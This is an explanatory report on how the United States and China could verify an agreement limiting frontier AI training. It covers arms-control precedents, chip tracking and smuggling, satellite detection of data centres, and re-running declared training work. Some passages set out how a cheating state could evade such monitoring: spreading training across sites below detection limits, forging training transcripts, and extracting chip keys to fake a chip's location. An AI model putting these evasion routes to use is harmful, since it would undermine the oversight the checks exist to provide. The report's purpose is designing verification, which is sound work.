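President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promised not to develop, produce or keep such weapons, but the treaty did not require inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

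In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines that secretly developed biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues report that it employed more than 50,000 people. It produced enormous quantities of anthrax, smallpox and other agents, some of them intended for intercontinental missiles. The Soviet army also ran its own laboratories.

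Many people in the Soviet programme thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that Soviet specialists had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. In the 1960s and 1970s it used double agents to feed Moscow false reports about American chemical weapons, and the historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that a similar deception falsely suggested that the United States had a secret biological programme.

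The belief that the Americans were cheating also suited the Soviet managers whose budgets depended on it, so it is hard to tell how far it caused the violation and how far it merely excused it. Inspections might at least have removed the excuse. In December 1991, 18 years after the Soviet programme began, Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw abandoned buildings that were convincing evidence the Americans had kept their word.

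The West had clues to the Soviet biological weapons program but no proof. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The US government made its suspicions public in 1980, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and no outside team could investigate at the site until 1992.

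Defectors revealed the secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek to the United States in 1992. Pasechnik's account led the British and American governments to protest privately to the Soviet leadership and obtain visits to four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The hosts kept some rooms closed and gave unconvincing answers about others. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and promised to end it, but an arrangement for mutual visits broke down within a few years, and foreign inspectors have never seen the main military laboratories.

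Biopreparat, a programme of 50,000 people, remained largely hidden for 16 years, until one of its directors left. This suggests that a large secret AI project might not leak soon. But a police state and closed borders helped keep Biopreparat secret, and it needed no supplies as conspicuous as tens of thousands of advanced chips.

Later attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. Members have exchanged annual reports on their laboratories and biodefence programmes since 1987, but nobody checks the reports. Negotiators then drafted a protocol that provided for declarations and site visits, which the United States rejected in 2001. It objected that a cheating country could still hide significant work at sites it did not have to declare, and that visits might expose companies' secrets. More thorough inspections would have made cheating harder to hide but put more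 of those secrets at risk.

### Experiments before agreement

Seismologists made more progress by working on the technology before their governments had agreed on a treaty. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from East, West and neutral countries. Its task was to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data, and it could not negotiate a treaty. From 1984 it tested the exchange in large trials with real recordings from dozens of stations. Governments used many of its designs when they negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. The resulting network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but the treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

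The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 settled a narrower dispute, over whether the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton cap that a 1974 treaty set on underground tests. Some American officials said it had, but their estimates relied on distant seismometers and assumptions about the rock. The ground under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the ground under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so formulas based on Nevada made Soviet tests look bigger than they were.

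Each country therefore invited the other to measure one of its explosions from close by, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened gave the size of the explosion. Both sides could then compare this figure with the distant readings. They signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. Private scientists had helped make this cooperation possible. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had agreed to install American seismometers near the Soviet test site.

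An AI version might have each country train a model of agreed size at one data centre while the other tried to measure the run with its own instruments. Daley proposes joint testing in short cycles, because a two-decade wait, as in seismology, would be too long for AI. The testing could begin with unofficial or separate national exercises.

Some of the unofficial work has started. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and ways to develop verification technology that both countries would trust. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, with officials and industry involved.

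Agreement among experts does not bind their governments. In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash conference, an unofficial meeting on disarmament, endorsed using sealed automatic seismic stations to monitor a test ban. Khrushchev called the endorsement an encouraging sign. Kennedy replied that the Americans who signed had spoken only for themselves and that none of them was a seismologist. The Group of Scientific Experts was harder to dismiss because governments had appointed its members and it had run trials.

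### How well the comparison with AI holds

Large data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that detection is possible at a scale of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though this figure comes from a single study, and researchers have hardly examined deliberate concealment. But a picture of a data centre doesn't show whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Counting missile silos was enough for SALT I because a silo has only one purpose.

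The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than the supply of uranium ever was. Many countries mine uranium, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Inspectors could count AI chips leaving a factory, much as they checked missiles leaving Votkinsk, but that count would not include the millions already sold.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools for use on AI and discusses three in detail. It rates a public database of news, patents, chip shipments and similar information as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It rates the feasibility of voluntary reports by developers as medium and that of detailed hardware inventories for each data centre as low, because the inventories would require an international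 body with the power to demand them.

A suspicious rival would want almost the opposite ratings, since a developer that hides a training run will not mention it in a press release or a voluntary report. Krawec's reason for the low rating also applies mainly to a worldwide system. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged lists directly, and the United States and China could do the same with lists of chips if they wanted to. A public database would then help check those lists, as the IAEA checks countries' declarations against open sources and its own inspections.

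Civilian use is a greater difficulty. Daley cites Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of missile silos with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in plants full of commercial secrets. AI data centres share some features with both. The IAEA has long dealt with civilian industry, but it can weigh plutonium and measure uranium's enrichment, whatever the owner intends. An inspector looking at a rack of chips learns only how much computing it could do.

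AI also changes faster than treaties do. In 1899 European powers banned projectiles that spread poison gas. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, which the ban's wording technically allowed, as Lamberth and Scharre note. A cap on training compute might have a similar gap, because a model can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computation to answer each question. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but by then they might need to measure something else. Any agreement would need a procedure for revising its limits quickly, without being ratified again.

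A finished model is also much easier to copy than a weapon. Soviet and American inspectors watched crews crush, burn and blow up missiles, and those missiles were gone for good. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions that frontier models can take up terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice, but drives holding that much data still fit in a bag. Nobody can prove that they have kept no copy. Biological weapons pose a similar problem, since one vial can restart a stockpile. A limit on new training is therefore easier to verify than a promise to delete existing models, and the verifier has to detect a forbidden run before it ends. A copied model still needs many chips to do a large amount of work, so counting chips would remain useful even after a copy had leaked.

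The United States and China are not equal in AI, either. Daley notes that some nuclear treaties rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, which an AI race may not offer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In 1961, the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin said that Moscow had resumed nuclear testing because the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union could not let it keep the advantage. Beijing objects for much the same reason to measures that could keep it from catching up.

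Unequal rivals have sometimes reached agreements. Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, because both had agreed to eliminate all the missiles the treaty covered. In 1922 Japan agreed to limit its battleship tonnage to three fifths of the American or British total, but the ratio caused lasting resentment, and Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936. An AI agreement could avoid a fixed ratio by setting one ceiling for everyone and letting the country behind catch up to it. The leader would then have to give up its lead, and Daley doubts that a country expecting a permanent lead would accept even an agreement to give warning of large training runs.

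## Counting chips and finding hidden data centres

At Votkinsk, American inspectors could count missiles as they left one factory. An AI chip passes through several factories, often in different countries, and may change owners three or four times before anyone switches it on. Verifiers can count the chip at each handover, but smugglers can also divert it there. If the counts miss too many chips, verifiers have to find the data centres where they ended up.

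### From the wafer to the rack

A chip begins on a silicon wafer, a disc 30 cm across on which lithography machines print circuits. The factory cuts the wafer into dies, the small rectangles that do the computing, and discards the faulty ones. A packaging plant mounts each good die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running. Assemblers build the packaged chips into servers, most of which go to cloud companies.

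| Stage | Who controls it | What a verifier could count | What the count could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lithography** | ASML alone makes the most advanced machines | Machines and their locations | How many chips each machine prints |
| **Fabrication** | TSMC makes almost all advanced dies | Wafers and working dies | Good dies that the factory reports as faulty |
| **Memory** | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks sold | Stockpiles from earlier years |
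| **Packaging** | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips with serial numbers | Chips from smaller packaging plants |
| **Sale** | Nvidia and other designers | Deliveries to the first buyer | Who finally receives the chips |
| **Installation** | Mostly large cloud companies | Serial numbers in the racks | Chips that never arrived |
| **Resale** | Distributors and previous owners | Reported changes of owner | Sales that nobody reports |

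In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory argue that so few companies are involved in the early stages of chip production that a verifier could track every new chip. If tracking failed, governments could still halt production.

The stages are most useful as checks on each other. A wafer holds about 60 dies the size of an H100's. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers and reports that half the dies worked, when in fact 55% did. It now has 30,000 good dies that appear in no record. But each H100 also needs five working stacks of memory, so finishing those chips would require getting 150,000 stacks without any of the three suppliers reporting the sale.

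Chips are harder to track once they are sold. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, relies mostly on chip companies' reported revenue. These companies record a sale when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and it may take weeks or months more before the chips are running in a data centre.

Smugglers use this part of the chain. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company typically imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000. The article cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China within three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, roughly the number needed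 for the 90-day training run described at the start.

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smuggling was happening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as placing the leak with "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia had stopped selling to one buyer, Megaspeed of Singapore, after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked, but Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Blocked inspections are grounds for suspicion, but they don't show where the chips went.

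### Registries and serial numbers

A chip registry would list every chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report each sale, move and retirement. Ownership is concentrated enough to make this practical. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so these five companies' records would cover most of it.

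Inspectors need not read every serial number to test a registry. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips at a site but has moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors check 100 entries at random, they will find at least one chip missing with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If only 500 chips are missing, the probability falls to 39%, and the inspectors need a bigger sample. They also need to check more than the serial number on the label, because an operator could put the right label on the wrong chip. Recent Nvidia chips contain a secret cryptographic key and can sign a message with it, and that signature is much harder to fake than a label.

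Owners could also take working chips off the registry by reporting them as broken. If 2% of a million chips fail each year, owners will write off 20,000, and some of those might still be running in another building. Owners would have to hand over dead chips or let inspectors watch them being destroyed, much as inspectors watched the destruction of missiles.

The registry should also include those who rent chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the US Commerce Department took a first step in November 2026 toward keeping Chinese companies from accessing clusters that could train advanced models.

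### Locating a chip by timing its reply

A verifier can also check a chip's location remotely, by measuring how quickly it answers a signal:

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most 1,000 km from it, because the signal has to go there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. Its new owner could delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but could not make it look nearer. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be, but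 a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy.

The main weakness is that the key can be extracted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that anyone who does this can fake the chip's location. A decoy computer near the landmark server could sign the replies while the real chip trained a model somewhere else. The method also locates a chip only to within hundreds of kilometres, which may identify a country but not a building, and it cannot locate a chip that never answers.

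Nvidia has software that works roughly like this. Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* described it in December 2025 as an optional update that data centre operators could also use to monitor the health of their chips. Because the update was optional, a smuggler would not install it. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department can audit their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that Nvidia will visit sites after delivery, and that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, which is a small fraction of what Nvidia sells in a quarter.

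The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a week before the vote, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips. On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bill was not yet law in early December.

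The bill would make the Commerce Department require a location or inventory check for advanced chips sent abroad. Signal timing may be only one of the accepted methods. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have accepted periodic on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that kept secure control of the chips, though the final text may differ.

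Chip companies objected. The Semiconductor Industry Association called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in a former congressman's opinion piece for Townhall, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Nvidia's announcement weakens that complaint, at least for honest customers. A harder objection to answer is the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's warning that the location feature could give hackers a way into the chips.

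Both the law and the software serve export control, in which Washington tracks chips that it doesn't want China to have. A mutual agreement would instead require Beijing to accept foreign checks on chips inside China and Washington to accept Chinese checks on American chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and neither government is likely to trust location software that a company from the other country writes and runs.

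### How many hidden chips would matter

The 10²⁶ FLOP training run used earlier gives a sense of scale. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the run needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is 29 days on 100,000 H100s or 289 days on 10,000. A cluster of 100,000 was the largest in the world in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled about every seven months, so the same run could now finish in a month on part of the largest cluster.

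The calculation also assumes that the chips use 16-bit arithmetic and work day and night on one run. Major laboratories now often train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the same 40% of rated speed, the run takes 1.5 million chip-days, and 10,000 chips finish it in 146 days instead of 289. Breakdowns would lengthen the run, and a secret programme would also need chips for preliminary experiments.

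Newer chips shorten the run further. One of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips does about 2.5 times as many operations as an H100, so a verifier that counted chips without noting their type could be badly wrong. The newer chip uses only about 1.7 times as much power, so a building with enough electricity for 10,000 H100s could hold the equivalent of almost 15,000, which would finish the original run in about 200 days.

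H100-equivalents are a poor measure of capacity for some kinds of work. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while raw 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory, and newer chips have more and faster memory. A limit on automated AI research would need a count that reflects memory size and speed.

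### Twenty million chips and their owners

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to ask how many of the world's chips outsiders can already trace. They give a total of 20.2 million frontier chips. The unit is evidently H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

| | H100-equivalents |
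|---|---|
| **Traced to a particular company** | 15.7 million |
| **Attributed to China as a whole** | 1.12 million |
| **Smaller companies and unknown owners** | 3.36 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could also trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is very high, because a million H100s could complete the example run in three days.

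Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites. The totals are uncertain too. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound of most estimates for particular chips and periods is about twice the lower bound, and the figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Fifty thousand hidden chips would be 0.25% of the world total, far too few to show up in estimates like these. Only a count based on serial numbers could reveal a gap that small.

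The stock has since grown considerably. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Figures from the data site Voronoi imply that the main suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If shipments kept to that trend, the world had around 33 million by the middle of 2026 and will have more than 50 million by the end of the year. If one in 20 is still unaccounted for, the gap will by then have grown from a million to more than 2.5 million.

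### What satellites and other methods can find

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat makes the site detectable. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of that equipment with the time each site would need for the example run.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 289 days |
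| **1,000** | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 8 years |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years |

A 10 MW data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite image. Satellite images can be taken without the permission of the country being photographed, which makes them a good first step in screening for hidden data centres.

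The 10 MW limit comes from a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sources. But none of these operators is known to have been hiding, and one that was could put its chips in a large factory that already had cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

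Other methods can narrow the search:

- Drones and aircraft can see details of a few centimetres and look at a building from the side. They still see only its exterior, and a country can close its airspace to them.
- Electricity records can reveal a site that draws the same power day and night. At 10 MW, so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. At 0.1 MW, so do millions of ordinary businesses. The local utility has to cooperate, and an operator with its own generators never appears in its records.
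- Intercepted communications help little if the whole run is in one building, because the heavy traffic between chips stays inside. An operator can also disconnect the site from the internet.
- Vibration and sound sensors can pick up pumps and fans, even underground. They have to be close by, so they can confirm a suspicion but not search a country, and dampers can weaken the signal.
- Permits, sales records, spies and whistleblowers can expose a site of any size. Smaller sites have fewer staff and leave fewer records, however.

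Combining satellite images with power records helps because a building that looks like a warehouse may use electricity like a data centre. The number of candidate sites limits how useful the results are to inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low because it omits many Chinese and corporate sites. Inspectors could check that many in a few years. Above 0.1 MW there are between 10,000 and 30,000, not counting other buildings that might conceal one.

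### When the search stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a policy stops working its enforcement breaking point, and they measure it by the amount of compute a violation requires. They compare eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them, of which four specify limits. The caps on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. On the assumptions used above, 289 days of secret work would break each cap with the following number of chips:

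| Cap | H100s needed | Could satellites find them at one site? |
|---|---|---|
| **10²⁷ FLOP** | 100,000 | Probably, unless the owner is very good at hiding them |
| **10²⁶ FLOP** | 10,000 | At about the limit |
| **10²⁵ FLOP** | 1,000 | Probably not |
| **10²⁴ FLOP** | 100 | No |

As algorithms improve, a violation needs fewer chips, which moves any agreement down this table. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a violation that took 10,000 chips at the start would take 1,250 three years later. One of the proposals would already require monitoring clusters as small as 16 H100s.

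Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first. They expect two other checks to work for longer: tracking new chips from the factory, and making sure that known chips aren't used to break the rules. Both deal with chips one at a time, so the size of the forbidden run matters less. In the worst case, inspectors could have a known data centre switched off.

This ranking seems right for a system in which both governments cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility, not commercial and legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Today's supply chain is also much leakier than the one they assume. If smugglers can divert thousands of chips, verification depends more on finding hidden sites, and the methods for doing that are the first to weaken.

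### Training spread over many sites

These single-building figures are less reassuring if a developer can link several sites. Ten hidden sites with 9,000 H100s each would all be below the satellite limit. Together they would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 40 days, even if they lost 20% of their speed by working far apart.

Training one model across several sites used to be infeasible because the connections between them were too slow. In ordinary training, the chips combine their corrections to the model after every step, perhaps every 10 seconds. For a model with one trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, that means exchanging about two terabytes, which takes 27 minutes on a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Newer methods let each site work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With one exchange every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes, the same connection is fast enough.

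Scher and Thiergart consider this a serious problem for any plan to exempt small data centres. Without an agreement, developers prefer a few very large sites, which are more efficient, but a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to spread its chips across many smaller ones. A verifier might therefore need to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips, or even fewer.

Spreading hidden chips across many sites also creates risks for the cheating state. Regular transfers of terabytes between supposedly unrelated buildings might attract attention, and a single isolated site would not need them. More sites also mean more landlords, technicians and deliveries. If each of ten sites has a 10% chance of exposure in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is exposed is 65%. With 100 smaller sites at 2% each, it is 87%. Finding one site would show that the state was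 cheating, even though it would not reveal the rest.

### Old chips and Chinese chips

A count at the factory would miss chips already sold, which make up nearly the whole stock when an agreement begins. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, these older chips would make up only 16% of the total after two years. But an agreement that restricted chip production would slow that growth, so older chips would remain a problem for longest under the strictest agreements.

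Each side would therefore have to declare its existing chips when it joined, and the other would compare the declaration with sales records. A government that expected an agreement could secretly set some chips aside beforehand. But AI chips generally last several years, and if the registry caught every new one, the government could not replace those that failed. A secret stockpile would be most dangerous in the agreement's first few years.

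Chinese production is a more lasting gap. According to Voronoi, Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, less than a twentieth of Nvidia's 2.96 million. But Huawei's shipments in China are rising fast, from just over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall. If each of those 572,000 chips did half the work of an H100, they could complete the example run in 10 days.

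Huawei's chips never pass through Nvidia's sales records, and Nvidia's location software won't find them. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes them with older lithography machines. Inspectors would have to count wafers, memory and finished chips inside Chinese factories, which Beijing has never offered to allow. Tracking the lithography machines would help somewhat. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. The Match Act, another measure in the defence package, would require ASML's engineers to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China, according to Eastland. Tracking will reveal less as Chinese companies learn to make and maintain their own machines.

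The best place to count Western chips is at TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which make most of them. But Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan is unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors. China would therefore have to rely on a third party's count or on records from companies it distrusts.

### Tracking chips or watching buildings

Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into chips, because few companies make them, the agreement limits the computing done on them, and a count stays valid however many buildings house them. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and distributed training makes the size of any one building less important. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise treat satellite images and public information as weaker supplements. To find hidden sites, they would rely more on intelligence agencies, interviews and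 whistleblowers.

Watching buildings can start immediately, without anyone's consent. It covers Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and chips made before an agreement as well as new ones. It can also catch a false declaration, since a government would have to explain a large data centre missing from the registry. A chip registry can't do any of this until both governments agree to it, and they might never agree.

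Chip tracking is the stronger foundation for a treaty, but relying on it alone would be unwise. Suppose a registry cannot account for 100,000 H100s. If they could all be in one hidden building, the other side might have only 29 days to notice a forbidden run. If satellites have ruled out any hidden site with more than 10,000 chips, the owner must either accept a 289-day run at one site or operate at least ten secret sites, each needing staff, power and connections.

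## Re-running declared work to check it

With a complete registry, a verifier would know where the chips are, but an operator could still label a forbidden training run as customer service. The verifier could check by repeating some of the declared work and seeing whether the result is the same. Repeating all of it would take as many chips as the original, and few operators would hand over their models and data. Under most proposals, the operator therefore records its work in a form it can't alter later, and the verifier rechecks a small random part.

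### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size, even a terabyte of model parameters, into a short string, often 256 bits long (64 hexadecimal characters). The same data always give the same string, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover the data from the string, or to find two sets of data that share a string.

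A developer can commit to a piece of information without revealing it by giving the verifier its hash. If the developer hands over the hash of its training data today and has to produce the data next year, the verifier will notice any edits because the edited data will have a different hash. The commitment proves only that the data have not changed since it was made. A developer can also commit to false records, so someone still has to check the contents.

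### From snapshots to a verdict

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combined these tools into a scheme for checking large training runs (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). It works as follows:

1. During training, each chip holds part of the model's parameters in its memory. At random moments, about once every ten days in the main example, the chip's built-in software pauses the work, copies those parameters and stores a hash of them for the verifier to find.
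2. The developer keeps a training transcript. This contains the code and settings, the random seed, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of these.
3. The verifier picks chips at random and inspects them for their serial numbers, their stored hashes and signs of tampering. The developer must supply a transcript that accounts for every hash.
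4. The verifier picks segments of the transcript at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next. The developer loads the data for those segments into a facility that both sides trust, which has no outside connection and no permanent storage. The computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the training from the first checkpoint, and compare the result with the second.
5. The facility reports only whether the developer passed. It can also test whether the run obeyed the agreed rules, for example on total compute or on the model's score in a test of dangerous abilities.

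In step 4, the developer passes if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the recomputed one, and ε is a small allowance for differences between chips.

The transcripts show that the declared runs took place as described. The snapshots on the chips are meant to expose runs that the developer left out, because a hash that matches no transcript must have come from an undeclared run.

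The number of chips to inspect is manageable for large runs. Suppose the limit is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer with 100,000 chips secretly trains to twice that. Shavit calculated that inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching the developer within a month of finishing. If the same run could be anywhere among 10 million chips, inspectors would need to examine about 6,000 a year. For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could cover 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100, which is roughly the world's stock in the middle of 2026. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. But every chip would need the snapshot software, which chips already in use may not be able to run securely.

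The largest gap is in step 4. A developer might invent a transcript that leads to the right snapshot but describes a different, permitted run. Researchers have already fooled earlier schemes of this kind, and a government might spend even more compute on the forgery than on the run itself. Shavit left the search for a provably secure method to future work. The verifier can make forgery harder by requiring every run to start from random parameters generated in a known way, and by having the developer commit to the training data before the run starts. Committing in advance doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers train frontier models, because the model's own attempts become training data during the run.

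A trusted facility would also need enough memory to hold a frontier model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces this requirement by dividing the work into blocks, by model layer as well as by training step. The operator saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next, and the verifier has single blocks recomputed inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor. The system worked on several open models with modest overhead. It is meant for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train an existing one further), and it assumes that they trust the enclave's maker, which the US and Chinese governments might not.

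### How many checks are enough

If a fraction p of an operator's records are false and the verifier checks k of them at random, it will find at least one false record with a probability of

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching it, whether there are a million records or a trillion. If the operator misreported only 0.01%, the verifier would need 32,000 checks for the same chance.

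Whether 0.1% is harmless depends on the total amount of computing. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.1% is the work of 100 chips, which would take 79 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Across 50 million H100-equivalents, roughly the world's stock at the end of 2026, it is the work of 50,000 chips, which would take 58 days. A verifier should therefore run its 3,200 checks at each large site rather than once for a whole country. Each record should also cover a similar amount of computing, since otherwise one false record among millions could hide a very large job.

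The formula assumes that the operator committed to its records before it knew which ones the verifier would choose, and that a check never misses a false record. If a check catches a false record only half the time, 3,200 checks have an 80% chance of catching at least one when 0.1% of records are false. False alarms are just as troublesome. If one in a thousand honest records fails its check, an honest operator has a 96% chance of failing at least one of the 3,200 checks.

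### Why identical work gives different numbers

Honest records can fail a re-run check because chips round their results, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling.

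In a language model, a tiny difference in the computation can change the next token, which then affects every later one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers. A verifier that required identical text would often wrongly accuse honest operators.

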